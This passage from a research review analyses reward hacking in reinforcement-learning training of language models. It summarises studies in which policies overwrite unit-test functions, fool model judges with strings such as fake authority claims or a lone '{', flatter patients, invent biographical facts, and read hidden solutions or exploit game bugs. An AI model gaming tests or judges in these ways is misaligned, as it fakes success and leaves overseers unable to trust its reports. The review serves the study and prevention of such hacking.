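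This mechanism follows from the documentation, but no experiment has isolated it. If it is right, part of the effect comes from how one company's software handles empty groups. The link between a flat task score and hacking might be weaker with a trainer that kept those groups in the average and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Is hacking a matter of dynamics?

Prime Intellect calls reward hacking "a dynamics problem" to complement the usual view that developers specify rewards badly. Every one of its runs contained a specification error, a bonus unrelated to the task, so the runs support only the narrower claim that training conditions affected how soon the policy exploited that error. A rule awarded the bonus consistently, and the policy could easily earn it by adding one word to a text. But a model judge's bias may be inconsistent, and exploiting it may require changes that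 also affect the quality of the answer.

Wu and Tang (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, directly varying how much reward models could earn honestly. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on LeetCode programming problems. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed every unit test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

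On medium and hard problems, both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. At first, many responses rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new checks. After about ten steps, the models switched to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded. From around step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the tests and solved 1.2% when it did not.

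Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase became shorter and successful hacking began sooner in both models. Because the exploit and the problems stayed the same, this test isolates the effect of honest reward better than a comparison of different tasks. Wu and Tang also tried easier problems without a limit. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to hacking, but the Llama model, which solved fewer of them, did return to it.

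The exploit in these runs is a false pass, which earns the same reward as a correct solution. The limit reduces the reinforcement of correct solutions but not of hacks, so it would favor hacking even if there were no fixed budget of learning signal. The experiment supports the claim that hacking starts earlier when reward for correct solutions is scarce, but it does not confirm Prime Intellect's explanation. It also does not cover saturated tasks, where a false pass would earn almost nothing extra and only a bonus would still be worth exploiting.

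### When the side reward simply varies more

A side reward can dominate training even while the main reward still has room to rise. In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes how the primary reward signal lost influence after the company added others. Ichihara and colleagues show how the spread of the rewards alone can cause this.

Their first theorem gives the correlation between one part of the reward, R, and the advantage, for very large groups:

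correlation = (σ_R² + X) / (σ_R × σ)

Here σ_R is the SD of that part, σ is the SD of the total reward, and X is the sum of that part's covariances with the other parts. A covariance is positive when two rewards tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. If the parts are unrelated, X is zero and the correlation is σ_R/σ, as in the previous section.

When rewards conflict, a sufficiently negative covariance makes the whole expression negative. Training then pushes that part of the reward down, even though developers included it to raise it. With two rewards, this happens to the one with the smaller SD when their correlation is below minus the ratio of the smaller SD to the larger. If the SD of readability is three times that of translation quality, a correlation below −0.33 is enough for training to lower translation quality.

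That ratio is realistic for the English-to-Japanese experiments. The readability scores of the Llama model's translations varied 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as their BLEURT scores in the four kinds of test text that Ichihara and colleagues examined. These figures measure the spread across texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group.

The table gives results for three models of about 3 billion parameters. The training rewards were BLEURT (the learned measure of translation quality) and the readability score. The last column, which the paper calls GPT-Eval, shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's translations to the ones it produced before training. MO-GRPO is the remedy Ichihara and colleagues propose.

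| Model and training | BLEURT | Readability | GPT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
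| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT scores in all three models. BLEURT could have gone higher, since Sarashina, a Japanese model, reached 0.70 when Ichihara and colleagues trained it on BLEURT alone. But according to the judge, only the Llama model's translations became worse overall. For the other two, the gain in readability apparently outweighed the loss of accuracy.

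The Llama model went furthest, avoiding difficult Japanese words altogether by not writing in Japanese. The English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability repeated only part of the source text, yet it received 0.57 from BLEURT, for a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation by the model trained with MO-GRPO scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 from BLEURT, for a total of 1.09. The English sentence was therefore the better response by the sum the developers had chosen, and any method that maximized this sum well enough would have favored it.

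### Giving each reward the same influence

MO-GRPO normalizes each reward separately, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and then adds the results. When two rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever its original scale. In all three models, BLEURT held steady or rose, readability rose slightly, and the judge preferred MO-GRPO's output to ordinary GRPO's.

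Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed scales estimated once from older translation data. This prevented hacking about as well, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. Larger groups made ordinary GRPO worse. Increasing the group size from two to six raised Sarashina's readability from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64.

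The Chinese experiments compare rebalancing a reward with repairing it. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO, which rebalances the reward, lowered it to 5.6%. Ichihara and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language. With the penalty, only 1.2% of outputs under GRPO were not in Chinese, and the judge's preference rate for GRPO's outputs rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO reached 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. The penalty therefore worked about as well as rebalancing, but the developers had to know about the exploit before they could add it.

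It is less clear how well the remedy works in other settings. In tests with larger models, GRPO showed no trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and only a small one in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose BLEURT score fell from 0.59 to 0.57. Another experiment combined a learned reward model, which tends to favor long answers, with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the reward model's score at the expense of the length reward. MO-GRPO left both close to where they started, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right outcome for conflicting rewards. They did not measure answer quality separately, so it is hard to tell whether MO-GRPO prevented hacking or mostly prevented learning.

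Equal influence is also the wrong goal if one of the rewards is a minor bonus. In the previous section's group of eight, four responses pass the task and a failing response earns the only bonus. Standard GRPO gives that failing response an advantage of −0.83. Normalizing the task score and the bonus separately gives it −1 for the task and +2.65 for the bonus, a total of +1.65, while a response that passes without the bonus gets only +0.62. The method that fixed the translations would therefore have sped up the spread of "silver" if the trainer had treated the bonus as a separate reward. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable for rewards of unequal importance or reliability, and suggest adding weights after the normalization. No version of the method can separate a bias from the rest of a single judge's score.

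### When the policy masters the easy reward first

Rewards can also differ in how quickly the policy learns to earn them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *COPO*, discuss training on math problems with two rule-based rewards, one for the correct answer and one for the required format. Formatting is much easier than reasoning, so they argue that the policy quickly learns the format and neglects the reasoning. Soon all responses in a group earn the format reward and none earns the reward for a correct answer, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

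The arithmetic supports this sequence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, rewards differ only because of format, so training reinforces only the format. Once all eight responses follow it, they all earn 0.1 and the group provides no training signal. Learning the format is not reward hacking in itself, since the developers want it. But the group is then in the same state as Prime Intellect's impossible task, and any other feature that the scorer happens to reward is the only thing left to reinforce.

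Han and colleagues state this as an observation but do not measure it, and their own attempt with a format reward turned out differently. They used the scoring from the example above to train two Qwen2.5 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. After 300 steps the average reward was still below 0.1, with no upward trend, so these models had not mastered even the format. A policy learns to earn an easy reward first only if it already earns that reward often enough to learn from it.

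## Which flaw in a judge does training find first, and how soon?

A judge usually has several flaws, and a policy can learn to exploit only those it already triggers occasionally. This may help explain a puzzling result in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy on math problems and had a small language model recheck the answers that a rule had rejected. Training went well with an off-the-shelf model in this role, but the policy learned to fool a version fine-tuned to judge answers more accurately. The original model had also accepted plenty of nonsense in tests, but the policy never exploited that weakness. A list of what a judge wrongly accepts is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn to exploit.

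### Counting rewarded exploits

Lyu and colleagues combine the judge's flaws with the policy's habits in a single number, which they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Propensity is how often the policy produces an exploit before training, and the acceptance rate is how often the judge accepts it. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's responses claimed authority instead of solving the problem, with text such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge accepted this sentence on 61% of problems. Each training step sampled 256 responses, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. The judge accepted responses that promised a proof and never gave one on 90% of problems. But only 0.59% of responses did this, so their exposure was just 1.35, and the policy exploited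 the claim of authority first.

The experiments cover 14 such patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. They include a lone "{", the word "True", random characters, a fake system notice, and the opening "Thought process:" with nothing after it. All of them produce false passes, because the judge is supposed to compare the policy's answer with a known correct one. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and a hidden rule-based checker supplied the true reward.

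By itself, this policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with exploits. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A pattern's propensity changed across versions while its acceptance rate stayed the same, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two.

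The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps. Four judges each trained all three versions of the policy, once on easy problems and once on hard ones (24 runs). Three more judges trained them on hard problems only (9 runs), and three control runs used a policy without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of test responses that used it to fool the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

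### What the policy exploited first

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. In five of those runs, the pattern led in neither of the two factors, acceptance rate and propensity.

These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Exposure also has a smaller advantage over the acceptance rate in predicting which patterns a policy exploits at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate. Many patterns never fooled the judge, so either measure could rule them out, and exposure is most useful for choosing among the rest.

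Lyu and colleagues also tested the two judges from the puzzling result. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The runs used the same three starting policies with both judges, so propensity can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but more likely to accept these exploits.

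Lyu and colleagues ran a stricter test with six new policies, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from either the acceptance rate or propensity, and recorded their predictions before training.

| Judge | Pattern with higher exposure | Other pattern | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
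|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | authority claim: 2.13% × 61%, exposure 3.33 | promised proof: 0.59% × 90%, exposure 1.35 | step 82 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | authority claim: 2.16% × 61%, exposure 3.37 | promised proof: 0.39% × 90%, exposure 0.89 | step 81 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.46% × 69%, exposure 4.33 | "Thought process:": 0.66% × 86%, exposure 1.46 | step 62 | step 40 |
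| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.58% × 69%, exposure 4.55 | "Thought process:": 0.56% × 86%, exposure 1.24 | step 59 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | promised proof: 1.40% × 90%, exposure 3.23 | fake system notice: 1.87% × 30%, exposure 1.43 | step 84 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | promised proof: 1.59% × 90%, exposure 3.66 | fake system notice: 2.02% × 30%, exposure 1.55 | step 74 | step 50 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. A prediction based only on acceptance rate would have been wrong in the first four runs, and one based only on propensity would have been wrong in the last two.

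### How soon exploitation begins

The predicted onsets come from a formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the main runs. The onset is roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure halves the time to onset. This would follow if a pattern needed a fixed number of rewarded responses to reach onset. The actual number ranged from 234 to 804, partly because the patterns became more common before onset.

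All six onsets in the table fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide (44 to 153 steps for the first run). Every onset came earlier than the central prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The formula therefore predicts the timing only roughly.

In every main run where a pattern took off, the first to do so had an exposure of at least 1.92, which corresponds to rewarded exploits making up 0.75% of all responses. Among the runs on hard problems with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 where at least one pattern reached this threshold and in none of the other eight. This result partly reflects how the threshold was chosen, since 1.92 is the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern. A fairer test sets the threshold using the first four judges and applies it to the other three. In eight of nine runs, that threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation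 would occur.

It is unclear why the threshold is so high. According to the formula, a pattern with an exposure of 1.92 should take off around step 144, and one with half that exposure should still take off just before step 300. Planted patterns tended to fade unless the judge accepted them, so some may have disappeared before they were rewarded enough times. The threshold is specific to this policy, learning rate and batch size, so other projects would have to measure their own.

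### Exploits have to beat the average response

Exposure counts how many times an exploit is rewarded, but GRPO reinforces the exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response, as the formula for false passes showed. Otherwise, training makes the exploit rarer, no matter how many times it is rewarded.

This explains the one wrong prediction in another set of runs. Lyu and colleagues repeated four main runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but the judge accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for responses overall. That lead was only four percentage points, and the notice never became common. The policy instead exploited the claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure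 but had a lead of 35 points.

The blocked runs also show that a single patch can achieve little. In two of them, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original runs. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

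The same arithmetic helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were easy or hard, exploitation occurred in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not become more common. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because 9.4 divided by 2.6 is still well above the threshold. The three judges that were easy to fool also accepted most responses to easy problems, so even patterns with a high exposure were accepted little or no more often than the average response. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the acceptance rate in their score with the amount by which it exceeded the average, the score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3%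 of the time. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty was not the only difference between them.

As an exploit spreads, it raises the average reward and shrinks its own advantage, which can let another exploit overtake it. In the fourth run in the table, the judge initially accepted about 22% of responses, so both "{" and "Thought process:" scored far above average. The policy produced "{" more often and exploited it first. Once "{" filled most groups, the average approached the judge's acceptance rate for "{", leaving it little advantage. "Thought process:" fooled the judge more often, so it still had an advantage and began to spread quickly at step 170. In three of the table's first four runs, the second pattern replaced the first by step 300. In the other, the policy stopped producing the second pattern before it could spread. Exposure before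 training therefore predicts which exploit comes first, but not necessarily which one ends up dominating.

A successful exploit can make honest attempts less common in the same way. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, so honest attempts fail far more often than the exploit does. Once the exploit raises the average reward, training discourages honest attempts.

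An exploit may also need to work on many different prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each, besides the correct one. Before training, these wrong answers made up 13% of accepted responses. Training reduced that share to 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The problems share the model's weights, so when the checker rejects an answer to one problem, training also makes that answer less likely on the others. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect. The patterns in the judge experiments, such as a lone "{", have an advantage because they don't depend on the question.

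### Biases in a rubric judge

A rubric judge gives graded scores, and its biases can raise the scores of good and bad responses alike. Wang and colleagues studied this case with CHERRL, their environment for giving a judge one deliberate bias at a time. One judge scored each response against the rubric from 0 to 1, and a second judge added 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. The policy trained on the sum, while the researchers recorded the two parts separately. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

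The four biases favored particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues tested each on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They placed the onset of hacking at the first step where the bonus had raised the average score by a set amount and the favored feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the score increase and from 15% to 30% for the share, and chose the step that came up most often.

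To explain the differences in timing, they calculated how strongly each feature was associated with success on the task during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. For example, if self-praise appears in 5% of successful responses and 9% of unsuccessful ones, the odds are 5 to 95 and 9 to 91, and the ratio is 0.53.

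| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range across thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | step 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | step 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | fixed layout | 0.86 | step 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 (478–492) |

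Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio was associated with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training for quality also makes the feature more common. When it mostly accompanies bad answers, the bonus and the rubric score push training in opposite directions.

This explanation is plausible, but six runs with one policy are weak evidence, and the odds ratios are unstable. For the fixed layout, the ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the relationship held. Yet with both bonuses, the fixed layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the favored words on HealthBench and a much later onset (step 316 against 133 with the 0.3 bonus, and 262 against 70 with the 1.0 bonus). Because this comparison is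 between different datasets, it does not refute the explanation, but the odds ratio alone is not enough to predict the timing.

An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. Hacking did not emerge with blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare, which would fit the exposure results. But they did not report the features' initial frequencies, so rarity may also have contributed to the late onset of self-praise.

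How early the policy starts exploiting a bias is a poor guide to the eventual damage. Training without a bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for blessing phrases, the score rose only to 43.2, and with a bonus for particular words, to 44.4. With the self-praise bias, which the policy started exploiting hundreds of steps later, the score fell to 36.1. Self-praise also did the most harm on a separate test of instruction following after training on VerInstruct.

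### How fast a bias spreads, and whether its size matters

After onset, most of the biases spread quickly, but the fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the layout was hard for the policy to produce, so they asked the untrained model for each feature directly. It produced the particular words every time, blessing phrases 99% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time, and the layout only 66% of the time. Difficulty is a reasonable explanation, but the layout could also have spread slowly because it conflicts with the instructions in some VerInstruct prompts.

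The size of the bonus barely affected this pace. The layout reached 20% of responses around step 170 and 30% around step 311, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, a larger bonus made favored words spread faster. They reached 20% of responses at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest. The reported onsets moved somewhat more, but this may partly reflect how onset is defined, because a larger bonus produces the same gap in scores with fewer biased responses.

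### Frequency and association in the same experiment

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured an exploit's frequency and its association with correct answers. Their models solved arithmetic problems, and a rule, instead of a judge, checked the responses. The rule accepted every correct answer and any response that contained a certain trigger.

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy learned to open its responses with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off too early. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote code it couldn't run, made up the output, and ended with almost no correct answers. Neither result would have been obvious from the checker's initial error rate.

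Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token triggers. When a trigger was common, accuracy collapsed if the trigger usually accompanied wrong answers and leveled off if it usually accompanied correct ones. Rarer triggers spread if they were associated with correct answers, but faded and did no harm if they were associated with wrong ones. The researchers selected triggers that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses, so "rarer" is relative here.

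The rule about beating the average does not explain why some triggers faded, since the checker accepted every response that contained one. They may have faded because each trigger belongs to a broader style of answering. Training penalizes wrong answers in that style that lack the exact trigger, which may make the trigger rarer too. If so, an audit that counts only exact phrases could overestimate the danger from some triggers.

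### When 1% of the examples is enough

Fine-tuning can also plant exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle: combine some numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The proxy reward came mainly from passing the test, so a model could earn it by making the test accept anything or by changing the target. A separate program measured the true reward by checking the solution against the original puzzle.

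Only two of eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, including those that passed by cheating. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 examples (1.2%) contained cheating.

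After fine-tuning, all six models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning brought cheating back in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 steps and, at their peak, cheated in 80% to 90% of responses. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout training and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

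A rough calculation gives a timing similar to that in the judge experiments. An edited test always passes, so exposure depends only on propensity. If a model copied the 1.2% rate exactly and each step used 32 puzzles with eight responses each, its exposure would be about 3.1, and Lyu and colleagues' formula would predict onset near step 90. This agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the models, learning rate and reward all differ, and Khalifa and colleagues did not report each model's exact propensity. Without those figures, we also can't tell whether the Llama model resisted the exploit or never picked it up from the examples.

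With the fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 examples, three smaller models began to cheat sooner when the share of cheating examples was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated in about 80% of responses at all three shares, while the two Qwen models ended up cheating less when the share was lower.

The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat without examples, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Both exploits earned full reward, so the difference probably came from what each model was already likely to try.

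### Flaws that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues ran their three controls without planted patterns against the judge that was easiest to fool. None showed exploitation within 300 steps, whereas all three matching runs with planted patterns did. The formula would put onset at more than 10,000 steps for an exposure of 0.03, although this extrapolates far beyond the data behind it. A larger training run samples more responses per step, so it could reach onset sooner. Planting the patterns was therefore necessary to study them on this scale, but the results don't show how often policies find such flaws on their own.

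Training sometimes finds a judge's flaw quickly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed against a model judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. It settled on this exploit within about 170 steps. In another, 94% of responses turned into "Thought process:". Such discoveries are not certain, since EleutherAI tried to elicit hacking in Qwen 3 models and failed.

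The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. The exposure experiments used a single policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and CHERRL used one with 4 billion. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model. Larger policies may produce exploits that are not on any list, and researchers can calculate exposure only for patterns they have thought to look for.

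## Do harder tasks lead to more hacking?

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard math problems, but Prime Intellect's planted word spread fastest on an impossible task and almost as fast on trivial ones. Neither experiment isolates the effect of difficulty, because Lyu and colleagues drew their easy and hard problems from different sources, and Prime Intellect reported only one run per configuration.

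### Three sets of programming problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, with the same rewards as Wu and Tang. They repeated each run with ten random seeds. The prompt mentioned that run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The policy could hack the reward by writing its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one. If its version checked nothing, any program passed.

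Each of the three training sets had 992 problems. The untrained policy solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked once hacks outnumbered correct solutions or the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level.

Hacking emerged within 400 steps in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. On average, it began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Even among models that hacked, those trained on easier problems scored about four percentage points higher on test problems. The trends were the same in runs where a monitor penalized suspected hacks.

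If difficulty made no difference, all four clean runs would end up in the easy group about 4% of the time, so the count alone is only moderate evidence. The evidence for the delay is stronger (p < 0.001).

Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to 800 steps to check whether easier problems might only delay hacking until after training ends. They found almost no change in any of the runs. However, they trained with a cosine schedule, which usually lowers the learning rate to near zero by the end of a run, and they do not mention the schedule when describing the extension. If the learning rate stayed low, the extra steps could not have changed much.

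The direction of the effect fits the earlier formula for false passes, which gives a hack about twice as large an advantage when the tests accept 20% of responses as when they accept 49%. But the policy failed about half the time even on the "easy" set, so the experiment doesn't cover saturated tasks.

The speed of the hacking is harder to explain. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post by the same researchers on an earlier version of the environment, reports that only 0.09% of the untrained policy's responses hacked or tried to. With 256 responses per step, exposure was at most 0.23. Lyu and colleagues' formula predicts that hacking starts after step 1,200 at that exposure, but every unmonitored run hacked within about 80 to 100 steps, so the formula evidently does not apply to this policy.

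Part of the reason may be that the policy also replaced the tests when its solution was correct. After training, 79% of responses were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but still defined the replacement test function. When a correct solution includes a replacement test, training reinforces both.

### Do the sets differ in more than difficulty?

The hard set excludes problems that the untrained policy solved in all 16 attempts, but the easy set includes them. On those problems, a hack usually appears alongside correct solutions that earn the same reward, so every advantage in the group is zero. The easy runs may therefore have had fewer groups from which the policy could learn anything, including how to hack. This effect of difficulty would be separate from competition between hacks and correct solutions.

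Harder problems might also prompt the policy to write its own tests more often, which would make the hack more likely from the start. Counting how often the untrained policy defined run_tests() on each set would show whether this happened.

Wu and Tang's experiment is the best available answer to both concerns. They kept the problems the same but limited the reward for correct solutions, and hacking began sooner. This supports competition as a cause, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between Wong and colleagues' sets competition explains.

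### When agreement earns half credit

Wong and colleagues also built a medical-chat task in which the hack earned less than a correct answer. The policy replied to patients' questions from an online forum, and a much larger Qwen model supplied the reward by judging whether each reply was consistent with a physician's. Human raters agreed with this judge on 48 of 50 examples.

Each training question ended with a patient's suggestion, which was correct half the time. In one example, a patient asks which everyday habits damage teeth and then suggests that smoking might strengthen the gums. A correct reply earned 1 point, an incorrect reply that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, and any other reply earned nothing.

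The half credit simulates a judge that rewards correctness but also favors agreement. Of their tasks, this one most resembles training with a biased judge, though a real judge's bias would probably be less consistent. Here, the judge's individual verdicts were accurate, and the bias came from a fixed rule that converted them into rewards.

The policy learned to agree with wrong suggestions for half credit, even though correct answers earned full credit. With the best monitors, this sycophancy was 22 to 23 percentage points lower, at about the same level as in runs without the half credit. The policy also began to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often and to validate patients' worries, although neither was directly rewarded.

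Wong and colleagues call agreement a suboptimal strategy, which is true for a policy that knows the right answers, but their policy initially answered only 25% of the standard questions correctly. A policy that always agreed would earn 1 point when the patient was right and 0.5 when the patient was wrong, or 0.75 on average. A policy that ignored the suggestions would have to be right about three quarters of the time to earn as much.

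Suppose the patient's suggestion is wrong and, in a group of eight replies, two are correct, two agree with the patient and four are wrong in some other way. The average reward is 0.375. A correct reply scores 0.625 above average and an agreeing one 0.125 above it, so training reinforces both.

If agreement then spreads to all six incorrect replies, the average reward rises to 0.625, which is more than agreement earns, so training favors only the correct replies. But on a question that the policy never answers correctly, agreement always earns the highest reward in the group. Agreement also earns full reward when the suggestion is correct, and because the policy uses the same weights for every question, it can learn to agree with incorrect suggestions too. Difficulty therefore affects how often a group includes a correct reply that earns more than agreement.

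The researchers also prepared an easier set of medical questions, which the untrained policy answered correctly 56% of the time. Switching to this set reduced sycophancy when they also used a better monitor. All of these runs had a monitor, so they don't show how much the easier questions would have helped on their own.

Their third task was writing short biographies. The reward combined scores for detail, factual correctness and quality, all based on the output of language models, and training gave detail double weight. The policy learned to invent dates, places and awards. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. In runs with one type of monitor, easier biographies led to slightly more hacking than the standard ones, which is a small counterexample to the idea that harder tasks lead to more hacking.

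The difference was small and could be chance, but easier subjects also might not help much because the reward for added detail can outweigh the reward for correctness. At double weight, the rise in the detail score is worth 1.32 points, while the correctness score can never be worth more than 1. Even a policy that had every fact right would therefore gain by inventing details if it could not raise the detail score honestly.

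### Choosing to hack after training

In all of these experiments, the policy learned to hack during training. A finished model's weights no longer change, but it may already be able to cheat, and may do so more readily when an honest attempt looks unlikely to succeed. Test-time experiments measure this tendency, but they don't show how training would change it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied difficulty directly, testing five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three games with five levels each. From the easiest level to the hardest, the number of guesses allowed in Wordle fell from six to two, the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi rose from three to seven, and the number of random moves used to scramble a sliding-tile puzzle rose from five to 50.

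Each model could also browse a simulated file system that contained the solution and the game's source code, which had a planted bug. In Wordle, for example, the game filled in any guess shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. A program recorded whether the model read the solution or exploited the bug, so the results didn't depend on a judge.

For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. Roth and colleagues ran only ten games for each combination, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and differences between adjacent difficulty levels are unreliable. The overall pattern is more convincing because it recurs across games.

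Difficulty also meant something different in each game. An honest Wordle player with two guesses depends mostly on luck. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved by a known method, but the minimum number of moves rises from seven with three disks to 127 with seven disks. A model that exploits the bug in that game may be saving effort on a puzzle it could solve.

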